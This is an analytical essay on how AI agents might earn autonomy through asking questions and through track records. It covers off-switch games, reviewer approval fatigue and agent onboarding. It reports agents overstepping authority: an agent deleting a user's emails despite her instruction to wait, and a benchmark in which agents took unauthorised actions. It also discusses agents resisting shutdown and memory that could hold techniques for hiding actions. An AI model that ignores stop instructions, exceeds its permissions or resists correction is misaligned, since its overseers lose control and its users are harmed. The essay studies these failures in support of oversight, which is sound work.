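A confident agent is sometimes right to ignore the person. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. They advise designers to represent uncertainty accurately, because an overconfident agent is hard to correct and an underconfident one achieves little. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, when the person is imperfectly rational, an agent will keep its off switch only if it has some uncertainty.

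An agent can also ask and then disregard the answer. Neth shows that if Alice's answers were wrong 2% of the time and the confident assistant were free to choose after hearing her, it would make the booking no matter what she said. A refund agent that behaved this way could keep its query rate high without giving the owner any control.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that an agent may decline to defer even to a perfectly rational person if it has information that she lacks. For example, the owner might see three lines about a customer while the agent can see the customer's whole order history. The paper also finds that telling the owner more can make the agent less willing to defer.

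All these games assume an agent that calculates expected values, and Neth acknowledges that nothing in the design of current language models obviously corresponds to that. The games therefore show when an agent would have a reason to defer, but they don't predict whether a current model will defer.

### The problem of fully updated deference

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Eliezer Yudkowsky works on AI risk, objects that uncertainty can't make an agent defer for long. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the argument and includes an exchange between Yudkowsky and Russell.

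The objection is that the off-switch game leaves out an option. An uncertain agent can avoid being switched off, learn what people want until nothing worth learning is left, and then act on its conclusions. By that point it has "fully updated" and has no reason to defer. If it can foresee this, it already has a reason to resist being switched off. And if its way of interpreting evidence is flawed, it may become confident in the wrong goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noticed this gap. In their game the off switch is the only source of information about what the person wants, and they warned that other sources might give the agent a reason to disable the switch.

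Russell replies that an agent could become certain of a terrible goal only if it had ruled out people's real preferences from the start. An agent that began by considering enough possibilities would stay cautious and ask permission. If its final goal were very slightly wrong, people would probably still be better off than if they had relied on their own efforts. He adds that continuing to observe is an action, which the agent should propose to the person unless it is guaranteed to be harmless.

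Yudkowsky answers that an agent can stop investigating while it is still uncertain. It does so when it no longer expects to find evidence that would settle its remaining doubts, and then it acts on the average of the possibilities still open. He thinks any learning rule people currently know how to write down would end up far from what they value. Even a perfect rule wouldn't produce an agent that let people switch it off, though nobody would need to. *Astral Codex Ten* identifies the crux as whether an agent could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct.

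Russell's first reply is sound, but it moves the difficulty to the agent's starting beliefs. Neth argues that specifying the right starting beliefs is probably as hard as specifying the right goal, which the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from doing. Yudkowsky's conclusion depends on his pessimism about learning rules, which the exchange does not establish. The exchange does support a narrower point, that doubt gives an agent a reason to defer while it is learning. The agent loses that reason when it stops learning, whether or not it has learned the right thing.

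The refund agent shows this on a small scale, without any resistance to being switched off. Suppose it has stopped asking at odds of 81 to 1 in favour of a wrong rule. The owner notices a refund and objects. If the agent treats her objection as one more answer that is right 90% of the time, the odds fall only to 9 to 1, so it still treats the objection as probably a mistake. A second objection makes the odds even, and only a third turns them against the rule.

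### Keeping some questions going

An agent that sometimes asks at random, even when it is confident, can correct a false belief. Suppose the refund agent does this on 2% of its decisions. If one of the owner's answers contradicted a wrong rule, the agent's estimated chance of error would rise to 10%, above its 7.5% limit, and it would start asking about that rule again. The owner would answer 20 extra questions per 1,000 refunds, at a cost of $60.

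Random questions reveal common mistakes much sooner than rare ones. A wrong rule that applies 50 times a year has a 64% chance of prompting at least one random question in that year, compared with 10% for a rule that applies five times. An agent could improve the odds for rarely used rules by asking about them more often, especially where a mistake would be serious.

The question also has to be able to expose the error. Harrison and colleagues tested a seller who tries a different price whenever their belief comes close to the trap. With a well-chosen experimental price of 0.50, the seller lost about as much over 2,000 sales opportunities as four opportunities would bring in at the best price. With an experimental price of 1, where the two demand curves cross and so predict the same sales, the loss equaled 144 opportunities. Asking the owner to confirm a refund for an unused pan on day three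 would be just as uninformative, because every plausible version of her policy allows it. The agent should mostly ask about cases on which the plausible rules disagree, but a few questions should be random, since the right rule may be one the agent never considered.

Random questions are slow to reveal that the owner has changed her mind. Harrison and colleagues assume that demand never changes, and Plaut and colleagues assume a mentor with a fixed policy. An agent can account for changing preferences by lowering its confidence in each record over time. Suppose each rule has a 1% chance of reversing in any month. A record that began with a 1.2% chance of being wrong would pass the 7.5% limit after just under seven months, while one that began at 7.3% would pass it after about a week. A single expiry period would therefore not suit both records.

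With 200 rules of the more reliable kind, the agent would need to recheck nearly 30 a month for as long as the shop stayed open. The query rate can fall a long way, but if preferences keep changing, it can't reach zero without errors rising. Rechecking a rule only when a case it covers next comes up would spare the owner questions about pans she no longer sells.

Corrections can fix an agent's confident mistakes without any extra questions, as they did in the PAHF tests after users changed their minds. But the owner can correct only the mistakes she sees. If she reviews one refund in ten, chosen at random, a wrong rule will produce ten wrong refunds on average by the time she catches it.

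The agent also must not read too much into her silence. With that level of review, about 21 refunds in a row without a correction are only as informative as one answer that is right 90% of the time, even if she catches every mistake she looks at. An agent that counted each uncorrected refund as an approval would soon be too confident to ask. A correction also comes too late for anything the shop can't undo, such as a message that reveals one customer's address to another, so only a question asked beforehand can help there.

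## What entitles an agent to act without asking

Suppose the refund agent has paid refunds of up to $50 for six months, and the shop owner has corrected only a few of them. She is thinking of letting it pay up to $400 without asking. The argument's fifth premise is that the agent's record gives her good reason to, but that depends on how well she checked the refunds, which kinds she checked, and exactly what authority she would be giving the agent.

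### Three things called autonomy

When people say that an agent has earned more autonomy, they could mean that it asks fewer questions, knows more about what its user wants, or has permission to do more. Writers on AI agents often use "autonomy" for all three. For example, *Defining AI Agents* (2026) includes a scale of autonomy whose first two levels depend on how many tasks a system can perform, while the top level also requires that nobody oversees it. Anthropic says its study of agent autonomy uses the word "somewhat informally" for how far an agent operates independently of human direction and oversight.

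An agent's ability to ask, its knowledge and its authority can each change without the others. If a developer removes the ask-a-human tool, the agent stops asking, but its knowledge of refunds and its permissions stay the same. If the agent reads six years of the owner's past decisions, it may predict her choices much better, but she may still want to approve every payment. If she raises its refund limit to $400 because she is going on holiday, its authority grows while its knowledge stays the same. It may then have more questions, since larger refunds bring unfamiliar cases.

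*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) similarly separates capability from justified authority. On this view, learning changes an agent but does not itself grant authority, so the agent's principal may need to decide again what it is allowed to do.

### A rule for earning authority

In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) turn the fifth premise into a formal rule. They work for the company Pheo and propose a system of this kind. Their small pilot scored the quality of an agent's output but did not test the rule, so the paper helps state the premise but provides no evidence for it.

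The agent has a separate level of authority for each skill. It might file returns by itself while it only drafts decisions about refunds. For refunds, the levels would work like this:

| Level | What the agent may do | What the owner does |
|---|---|---|
| Observe only | Read her past decisions, produce nothing | Decides every refund |
| Sandbox | Write practice decisions | Reviews all of them |
| Draft | Prepare real refunds | Approves each one before payment |
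| Autonomous | Pay refunds | Steps in when something unusual happens |

The system divides the agent's work into windows with the same number of decisions in each. The correction rate for a window is the number of decisions that a person corrected, divided by the number of decisions in the window. After the observation stage, the agent moves up a level only if:

- its correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier;
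- its correction rate is at or below a fixed limit;
- enough of its decisions pass an automatic quality check, if a validated one exists; and
- a person has recorded a decision to promote it.

Suppose each window contains 100 refunds, the limit is 5%, and the owner corrects 14, 9, 6 and then 4 refunds in four successive windows. The latest rate, 4%, is below both the limit and the 14% rate three windows earlier, so the agent qualifies (assuming there is no quality check). But it keeps drafting until she records her decision to authorise it. If the rate later rises above a separate limit, or if new cases look too unlike the old ones, the system demotes the agent without waiting for her. The agent must then qualify again, and she must authorise it again.

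Read literally, the rule would never promote an agent that needed no corrections in any window, because its correction rate could not fall below zero. That is easy to fix, but the correction rate also depends on the reviewer, which is harder to deal with.

Other proposals also let agents gain authority slowly and lose it quickly. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI systems, recommends at least three work cycles before an agent's first promotion, five before the next and eight before the last. Any member of the team can demote the agent immediately, without formal approval. In *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026), a person authorises every promotion and the agent never sets its own level.

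### How long a good record has to be

With the earlier costs of $3 for a question and $40 for a wrong refund, the agent should act alone only if its error rate is below 7.5%. If a wrong refund costs $400, the limit falls to 0.75%.

If the agent's true error rate is *e*, the chance that it handles *n* refunds in a row correctly is (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>. By the usual 95% standard, the owner can rule out an error rate once that chance falls below 5%. She needs 39 refunds without a mistake to rule out a rate of 7.5%, and 398 to rule out 0.75%. A small shop might take years to handle 398 refunds of $400.

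Her six months of small refunds may be little help in judging $400 ones, because customers who want that much back may have different problems and different reasons to exaggerate them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends widening authority one step at a time within a single class of action, and not counting evidence from one class towards another. Under that rule, a clean record may never be long enough for rare and expensive decisions. The owner could reduce the possible loss instead, perhaps by delaying large payments for a day so that she can cancel them.

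### How people widen an agent's authority

In practice, people give agents more authority without any such rule. When Anthropic studied Claude Code, it required users to approve each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

Experienced users let Claude work without approving each action first, even though they had no less reason to step in. They interrupted around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions, where a turn is the period from when Claude starts working to when it stops. Anthropic's explanation is that new users rarely need to interrupt because they check each action beforehand, while experienced users step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also give Claude harder tasks.

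The interruption rate can't replace the correction rate in Weber and Taneja's rule, because people interrupt for many reasons. In about 32% of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 5% the user had changed the requirements.

The comparison also doesn't show that experience made people more trusting. It covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study came out in February had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that much may have been more willing to hand over control from the start.

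Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. An agent can therefore have broad permission to act and still ask many questions. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

Among Anthropic's own staff, the pattern was closer to what the fifth premise describes. From August to December, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Claude judged which sessions had succeeded, and the figures don't show how much of the change came from better models and how much from staff learning to use them. Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. That is a claim about ability, and software is unusually easy to test compared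 with work like issuing refunds, where no test fails when the agent makes a mistake.

### What an approval proves

A low correction rate is reassuring only if the reviewer would have noticed mistakes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those actions were probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents.

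One reason may be that plans are easier to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares approval designs and finds that plans and previews of file changes give people the most information, while a raw single-line command gives them the least. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes a command that runs a file called setup.py. The command looks routine, but whoever approves it also approves any code inside the file.

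To measure how well people notice danger, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. They missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session, when they caught about 17%, and they caught about 5% after 50 or more prompts. People may be more careful with their own files. Anthropic also published the result to support a change that reduces prompts.

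Suppose 5% of an agent's proposed actions are bad, and a reviewer approves 98% of the safe ones. If she also approves 86.4% of the bad ones, as the testers did, the chance that an approved action is bad is

(0.05 × 0.864) ÷ (0.05 × 0.864 + 0.95 × 0.98) ≈ 0.044.

A reviewer's approval lowers the chance that an action is bad from 5% to about 4.4%. If she has already answered 50 prompts and catches only 5% of bad actions, her approval lowers it to about 4.9%. A refusal is more informative because it raises the chance to 26%.

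This reviewer would refuse 2.6% of the actions of an agent that is wrong 5% of the time and 2% of the actions of one that never made a mistake, a difference of less than one refusal in 100 refunds. Imperfect checking also lengthens the record needed for large refunds. With perfect checking, the owner needed 398 refunds without a mistake to rule out an error rate of 0.75%. If she caught only 13.6% of mistakes, she would need about 2,900 refunds without catching one.

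A tired reviewer can even make an agent appear to be learning. Suppose the agent gets 40 of every 200 refunds wrong and never improves. If the owner catches 17% of its mistakes at first and 5% later, her corrections fall from about seven per 200 refunds (3.5%) to two (1%). The agent then passes both of Weber and Taneja's tests of its corrections.

Weber and Taneja acknowledge that a correction rate can be low because the reviewer has stopped checking carefully, so they recommend occasionally testing reviewers with planted cases. If the owner caught 5 of 20 planted mistakes, she probably corrected only two of about eight wrong refunds, although 20 cases give only a rough estimate. *Making Agents More Consistent* also recommends recording how long each reviewer takes, how often they refuse and how often they open the evidence.

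People can do much better than Anthropic's testers. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who reviewed actions as they came up approved 40.3% of those that went beyond what the agent should have done. If we use that rate in the earlier calculation, an approval would lower the chance of a bad action from 5% to 2.1%. How much the owner can learn from an approval therefore varies with the task and the prompt, and she would have to measure it for her own shop.

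Other participants in that experiment wrote a permission policy in advance. In the initial sample, their policies blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than case-by-case review did. The policy group had only 16 people, and the plausible range is about 10 to 40 points. The result still fits the argument's first premise, since people judged particular actions better than they wrote rules for them.

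Turning off the prompts altogether is even weaker evidence. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have used a mode that skips permission prompts or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving. If the owner clicks "don't ask again" during the Christmas rush, she gives the agent more authority, but she may only want to get back to packing orders.

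Jarmak argues that shallow review is rational when checking takes far more effort than approving and a mistake seems unlikely. Telling the owner to concentrate harder would not reduce that effort. In five experiments Jarmak cites, people were less likely to accept wrong answers from an AI system when checking took less effort or when errors mattered more. A refund prompt could put the customer's photo, the order and the relevant rule next to the proposed amount, so the owner could check it in a few seconds.

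### Weeks of good conduct on a test inbox

Watching an agent carefully in one setting may still not show much about how it will behave in another. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, writes about Summer Yue, who works on AI safety and alignment at Meta. Yue spent weeks trying OpenClaw, an AI agent that ran on her own computer, on a test inbox. It worked well, and she moved on to her real one.

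Meta's AI alignment director asked her OpenClaw agent to suggest what to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to", according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director*. The agent started deleting emails anyway. She messaged it from her phone to stop, but it continued until she ran to the computer and shut the agent down. Accounts differ on whether it deleted the whole inbox or a large part of it.

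Yue thought the size of the real inbox was to blame. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* describes the likely mechanism, which developers call context compaction. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long task fills that space, the agent compresses the earlier text. This apparently removed Yue's instruction to wait. She had already deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files.

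Futurism quotes her saying that the agent had "gained" her trust with less important email, and she called her overconfidence a "rookie mistake". But if the test inbox never filled the model's input, several more weeks of testing would not have exposed the problem. Even a rule against using evidence from one class of action to justify another might have let her move the agent from the test inbox to the real one, because the task was the same in both.

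This single incident, told mostly by the person it happened to, doesn't show how common such failures are, but it does show that an agent may be able to do things it has no permission to do. Yue never gave the agent permission to delete anything from that inbox, but the software let it, and her refusal existed only as text for the model to read. A $50 refund limit would have the same weakness if it were written only in the agent's notes rather than built into the payment system.

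### Exceeding authority while getting the job done

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, tested whether agents stay within their authority when nothing blocks them. They developed 286 tasks from 44 documented cases in which an agent had overstepped. Each task has an instruction, a definition of success, and at least one action that the instruction doesn't authorise. In one, a user asks the agent to find the cause of a programming error and consult a forum, and the agent oversteps if it posts there from the user's account. A simulated user answers the agent's questions but refuses any proposal to overstep.

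Four models tried every task at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses, and they overstepped in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol in its best configuration to 26.6% for GLM 5.3 in its worst. Overall, the rate was almost the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) and high effort (19.1%).

The experiment by Zhang and colleagues doesn't show how often agents overstep in ordinary work, although they write that someone who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one. They built the tasks from situations where agents had already overstepped, and put some pressure to overstep into each one. But they counted only actions listed in advance, so they may have missed some oversteps.

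The results suggest that an agent's success at tasks is a poor guide to whether it stays within its permissions. Agents completed 92.2% of the tasks but overstepped in 19.1% of the runs they completed. Across the 24 combinations of model, effort and harness, the completion rate did not correlate with the rate of overstepping. More than a third of the runs with an overstep were on tasks where it caused no direct harm, such as reacting to the user's own code submission without permission. An owner who checked only the outcome, such as whether a customer received the right refund, would miss these oversteps.

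The researchers also ran 30 of the tasks three times in each configuration. In 24.3% of these sets of three, the agent overstepped at least once. If every run carried the same independent 19.2% risk, that figure would be about 47%, so the oversteps were probably concentrated in particular tasks. A refund agent might behave well for months because the one situation in which it oversteps has not come up.

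Some of the pressures came from memory. In one type of task, the agent remembered an instruction that had expired but still seemed to apply. In another, it relied on information from an earlier session when it should have checked the current one. So the preference record that lets an agent ask less can also lead it to exceed its authority. For example, the refund agent might remember that the owner waived the $50 limit during a product recall, and keep paying larger refunds after the recall ended.

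Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that the questions caused the difference. In 214 of the 313 runs where the agent both overstepped and asked at least one question, it asked only after it had first overstepped. A user therefore can't assume that an agent that asks many questions asks them before overstepping.

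### Taking authority back

An agent's track record may become a poor guide to its behavior when its model or harness (the software around the model) changes. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for programming agents, would automatically reduce an agent's authority if its test results got worse, for example after a model upgrade. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in about 14% of runs in two harnesses and 18.9% in the third. If the owner's supplier replaces the model or the harness, her six months of refunds will be the record of a system she no longer uses.

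An agent's authority can also stop being justified even if the agent hasn't changed. Shajari gives the example of a trading agent tested in normal markets. A severe disruption makes those tests a poor guide, so the agent's authority should shrink, perhaps to smaller trades or recommendations only. In the shop, a faulty batch of pans might similarly raise refund requests from three a week to eighty, and few of the agent's earlier decisions would resemble the new ones.

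Reducing the limit may not stop a payment already on its way. Suppose the agent approves a $300 refund overnight, and the payment system holds it until nine in the morning. At eight, the owner cuts the limit to $50. If the system checks only that the refund was approved, the money still goes out. Shajari's solution, tested so far only in simulated trading, gives the agent's authority a version number that changes whenever the authority does. Each approved action carries the version number from the time of approval, and the system checks that number again just before the action takes effect. The $300 refund would have an old number, so the payment system would reject it and the agent would have to ask.

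## How far an agent resembles a new employee

The hope that an agent will need less supervision as it learns often rests on a comparison with a new employee. Written out as an argument, it goes like this:

1. New employees ask a lot at first, absorb the unwritten standards of the workplace and gradually earn discretion.
2. Agents that ask questions and remember the answers resemble new employees in the ways that matter.
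3. Therefore, organisations can bring in agents much as they bring in new employees.

### The case for treating agents like new staff

Fuller (2026) argues in *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents* (Harvard Business Review) that companies miss out on AI's value because they haven't changed how they organise work around it. He recommends treating an agent less like new technology and more like an employee, with a defined role, clear limits, explicit accountability and regular evaluation. He expects companies that introduce agents gradually and measure them against set standards to see less confusion and more trust.

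In *Your AI agent can be a teammate*, an opinion piece in Fortune, Ferrazzi and Smith (2026) found that people tend to approach an agent as a tool, an intern, a service provider, a teammate or an expert. The intern is closest to the argument above. A manager gives the intern context, inspects the work closely, corrects mistakes and gradually adds responsibilities. The shop owner might likewise start her agent on returns of unused pans, read every decision, and add harder cases as mistakes become rarer.

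Ferrazzi and Smith let an agent's category change with the situation. The same system might be an expert when it analyses a large dataset and an intern when it meets an unfamiliar situation. This addresses the objection that an agent, unlike an intern, can be brilliant at one task and hopeless at the next.

This is sensible advice, and managers already know how to supervise someone they only partly trust. But much of it would also apply to an agent that never learned anything, just as a temp who stays for a week still needs a defined job and a supervisor. The further claim that managers can supervise an agent less as it asks questions and remembers the answers depends on how newcomers learn and whether agents can learn the same way.

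### What newcomers ask and what they pick up by watching

*Newcomer Information-Seeking* (Morrison, 1993) surveyed 205 new accountants one, three and six months into their jobs. They got technical information mainly by asking and other kinds mainly by watching. They relied mostly on peers, not supervisors, to learn about the firm's norms and social life. These patterns held steady over the six months. Their information-seeking, which included watching as well as asking, was related to their performance, their satisfaction and whether they meant to leave.

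New employees do seem to absorb unwritten standards, but asking the boss is not the main way they learn them. The accountants asked questions about technical matters but learned most other things in another way. An agent that knows the workplace only through an ask-a-human tool lacks that other way of learning.

Larger reviews also suggest that asking plays a modest part. *Newcomer adjustment during organizational socialization* (Talya Bauer and colleagues, 2007) combined 70 samples of newcomers. The results broadly supported a model in which asking questions and the employer's introduction programme help newcomers understand their role, feel able to do the job and win acceptance. These are in turn associated with better performance, more satisfaction and less turnover.

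Information-seeking correlated weakly with the three measures, from 0.14 to 0.17. Bauer, Erdogan and colleagues updated the review in *New Horizons for Newcomer Organizational Socialization* (2025), using 183 studies, and found somewhat stronger correlations, from 0.19 to 0.25. The correlation with job mastery was 0.19, so differences in information-seeking statistically accounted for less than 4% of the variation in mastery. That correlation was only 0.06 in countries such as the United States, Australia and France, compared with 0.28 in countries such as China, Japan and Greece.

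Bauer and colleagues then analysed several influences together. Newcomers with a proactive personality, a structured introduction or supportive colleagues did better on all three measures. Asking was related only to acceptance. These correlations don't establish causes, but they suggest that much of what a newcomer gains from asking is acceptance by colleagues, which is no use to an agent.

It's also unclear whether newcomers ask fewer questions over time. *Feedback Seeking Following Career Transitions* (Callister, Kramer and colleagues, 1999) followed people for a year after they transferred to new jobs. These employees asked their peers for feedback less often over the year, but kept asking their supervisors as much as before. Those who were clearer about their role went on to ask peers less. The review *Beyond the strategies of feedback seeking* notes that some researchers have found such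 questions stable over time, while others have seen them decline.

*Feedback-seeking Behavior of New Hires and Job Changers* (Brett and Weingart, 1990) surveyed 67 managers at three and six months. Those new to the company seemed to seek more feedback if they had settled in well. All of this work concerns feedback on how someone is doing, which is closer to correction than to clarification. Questions about what to do in the first place may become less frequent sooner.

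When a newcomer asks fewer questions, they may have become embarrassed to ask. In *Conveying More (or Less) Than We Realize* (Ashford and Northcraft, 1992), 67 students played a manager responding to ten memos and could request comments on each response. They requested comments 6.5 times on average when working in private, 4.8 times with two observers who were supposedly not judging them, and 3.8 times with observers who were there to judge what kind of person they were. The observers could see when a student requested comments but could never read the comments. Students were more nervous about asking when others were watching, and this nervousness statistically accounted for much of the drop in requests.

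Students' beliefs about other participants mattered even more. Students who were told that a typical participant made about nine requests made 6.5 on average, while those told the typical number was about one made 2.7. But being watched still had an effect on students who knew that everyone asked.

Ashford and Northcraft also tested whether asking makes people look bad. At a college, 312 managers responded to a short story in which a colleague called Bob asks either for feedback on his presentation or for a copy of an article. Asking for feedback improved managers' opinion of Bob if his record was superior, but not if it was average. It made no difference whether he was new. The managers were judging an imaginary colleague, but if they judge real ones the same way, strong performers avoid asking for no reason, and average performers don't improve their reputation by asking the questions they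 may need most.

In *Showing commitment or incompetence?*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied 394 newcomers and their supervisors. They found that asking a supervisor affected newcomers' work in two opposing ways, one of them through the worry about seeming incompetent.

The owner can't assume that a new employee who asks no questions has learned the job. The same is true of an agent, which may have become confident in the wrong rule.

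### Comparing the two point by point

**Common sense.** A new employee at the shop has spent years being a customer. He has returned things and waited in hospitals, and nobody has to tell him not to mention one customer's illness to another. The agent has read far more than he has and probably knows more about carbon steel and consumer law. But the employee is better at following rules that nobody thought to state. Agents in the AM-Bench experiment often broke such rules while finishing the job. The employee also overhears the owner on the phone and sees her face when a customer is rude. The owner can close part of this gap by letting the agent read her past decisions and emails, which it can do in minutes.

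**Something to lose.** An employee who pays his cousin a fraudulent refund can lose his job and his references, and the police may charge him. An agent has no wages, career or property at stake. Using an agent may change the owner's legal position less than she expects, because employers often have to answer to customers for their staff's mistakes anyway. Ferrazzi and Smith likewise insist that people remain accountable for an agent's work. But an employee's personal stake gives him a reason to be careful when the owner isn't looking, and an agent lacks that reason. This favours the employee, though the same stake also gives people a reason to hide mistakes, and an agent has no relatives to favour.

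**Willingness to object.** If the owner tells an employee to refuse a refund that the shop had promised, he can argue, refuse or resign. He stands to lose something by doing any of these, so the owner has reason to take his objection seriously. A language model can also object if its training and instructions lead it to, but it risks nothing by doing so, and its developer can make objections more or less common in the next version. The employee probably has an advantage here, but a small one, because people who avoid asking for feedback in front of an audience may also avoid telling their boss that she is wrong.

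**Fear of looking ignorant** is one difference that favours the agent. In *Reflections on the looking glass*, Ashford, Blatt and VandeWalle reviewed two decades of research and grouped people's motives for seeking or avoiding feedback into three: reaching a goal, protecting their ego and protecting their image. An agent has no standing in the shop to protect, so it could ask the owner to explain the same thing five times. Current models often guess instead of asking, because of how developers trained them. But embarrassment can be useful, because it makes people look something up before they interrupt. The model in the ADAPT kitchen experiment lacked this restraint and asked more questions than it needed to.

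An agent can apply one answer to far more cases than an employee can, so each minute the owner spends answering covers more decisions, but a misunderstanding also causes more mistakes. Suppose an employee decides 50 refunds a week, an agent at a larger retailer decides 5,000, and both have misunderstood a rule that applies to 4% of cases. A manager who reviews 25 randomly chosen refunds a week will find about one mistake in the first week in either case. By then, the employee will have made two mistakes and the agent 200. The agent has the advantage only if its answers are right or the manager reviews proportionally more decisions as its workload grows.

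The employee works for one shop, while the model behind the agent may serve thousands. In the discussion under Seth Herd's essay *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025), a reader gave a practical reason for sharing one model among users. If a company trains a separate model for one user, it can no longer send that user's requests to whichever machine is free, because only some machines hold that model. Another reader agreed that OpenAI did not appear to train a separate version of ChatGPT for each user. ChatGPT either had a detail from an earlier session or lacked it completely, which suggested that it was looking up text. The shop's agent therefore probably runs on the same model as the agent next door, but with different notes.

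The owner might need years to build up a clean record of 398 large refunds, but a hundred similar shops using the same model could together build one with about four refunds each. Their combined record would help show whether the model can spot a forged receipt, but not whether it knows how generous the owner wants to be.

But the shops would also share the model's weaknesses. A customer who found a story that got money out of one shop's agent could use it at all hundred shops, whereas a hundred employees would not all fall for it. Sharing a model therefore makes it easier to gather evidence of competence for an agent than for an employee, but harder to contain a failure.

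**Memory.** When an employee leaves, much of what he knows goes with him. An agent's notes stay with the business, and the owner can read them, copy them to a second shop before it opens, or delete a rule she regrets. This is a clear advantage over an employee, even though agents often fail to find or follow what is in their notes.

### When memory changes what an agent is trying to do

Herd uses "memory" for anything an agent learns in use that persists beyond a single session, and argues that it can change the agent's goals in practice as well as its knowledge.

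Herd says that agents without memory are reportedly maddening to supervise, which gives developers a strong economic reason to build agents that learn on the job. A person who could not form new memories would be maddening to supervise too. They could do simple office work from written instructions, but would never learn the exceptions and common errors that other workers pick up.

Someone's beliefs affect how they pursue their goals. Herd gives the example of a child who realises that meat comes from killing animals and becomes a vegetarian. Similarly, developers might train an agent to be helpful, harmless and honest towards people. If the agent concluded that "people" includes some animals or AI systems, and stored that conclusion, it would apply the same stated values very differently.

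Herd thinks it would be hard to block such lessons without also blocking useful ones. The memory an agent uses to store which folder reports go in could also hold a technique for hiding its actions.

The refund agent could change in a more ordinary way. Suppose the owner often approves whatever settles a complaint quickly, and the agent correctly records in its notes that she wants fewer complaints. It might then make complaining harder, perhaps by leaving the shop's phone number out of its emails. If she read the notes, she would find nothing wrong, so being able to read an agent's memory protects an owner less than it seems to.

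One reader went much further than Herd, calling his point one of the main reasons most current work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, will fail with future systems. Herd replied that the language model is still worth training well because it will be central to such an agent, but that current methods probably don't address this gap. Another reader imagined an agent concluding that its widespread use was bad for humanity and refusing to cooperate. Herd said this was one of many positions an agent might reach if it could reason and remember its conclusions, and that the outcome is very hard to predict.

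The change need not be for the worse, and Herd accepts that reflection could make an agent's values better or worse. A reader who had watched ChatGPT's memory file fill up felt that the model understood them better and appeared to share their values and interests. The user could edit or clear the file, but the model wrote most of it. Advocates of gradual transfer hope that agents will come to share their principals' values.

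Herd's evidence is thin. It is mostly reports of chatbots claiming to be self-aware, or making radical statements after long conversations with each other, and Herd had not examined those reports closely. Herd proposes testing the idea by giving agents memory in simple text-based worlds and seeing which beliefs they form. At the time, Herd knew of no agent that directed its own long-term learning, but Claude Code now writes notes for itself.

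Poor memory may limit the problem for now, because a belief the agent never retrieves can't change what it does. In the MemPABench tests, agents often failed to retrieve preferences. Better retrieval would remove that limit, but the gradual transfer of preferences also depends on it, so the transfer is hard to separate from the problem.

An agent may be uncomfortably like an employee in that both can learn things at work that change how they behave. An employee might learn, for example, that nobody counts the petty cash. Employers can't inspect their staff's beliefs, so they check for missing money by counting the cash regularly.

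### What to borrow from onboarding

The research on newcomers gives the owner a reason to prepare an introduction for the agent, instead of starting it with an empty file and waiting for questions. She could give it a year of past refunds to read, including the ones she argued about, and walk it through the hard cases. Since the accountants learned their firms' norms mostly from peers, she could also have the agent ask her staff some questions.

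Fuller's defined role and clear limits are worth copying too. *Onboard an AI Agent Like an Intern*, advice from the human resources research group i4cp, adds that every agent should have a manager responsible for what it does. It recommends reviewing the agent's performance and permissions every quarter, because an agent that works well at launch may drift. Herd's argument also supports such reviews, and supports running test cases in them as well as reading the notes. But a quarterly schedule suits the pace of human work. An agent that decides 5,000 refunds a week would decide 65,000 between reviews, so the owner of a busy agent should schedule reviews by the number of decisions.

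Length of service is a poor reason to give an agent more discretion. After a year, an employee is the same person with more experience, but the agent may be running on a different model. The owner also shouldn't rely on fear of consequences to make an agent careful, or assume that it understands the job because it has stopped asking questions. BNY, a bank that launched its first "digital employee" in 2025, told Ferrazzi and Smith that it monitors these agents as rigorously as the rest of its technology.

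Calling an agent an employee may make people less likely to catch its mistakes. Ferrazzi and Smith cite a study by Emma Wiles of Boston University in which people caught 18% fewer errors when the work was attributed to an "AI employee" rather than a chatbot. They conclude that companies should take the language of teammates more seriously and set clearer standards to go with it. It would be simpler to set those standards without calling the software an employee.

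## How a few answers can fit the wrong preference

An agent that reads a year of the shop owner's refunds may find that several different rules fit all of them. It may then pick the wrong rule even if the owner meant every answer and nobody decided to stop asking too soon, because the answers can be too few or too similar to reveal the preference behind them.

### Eight rules for the same refunds

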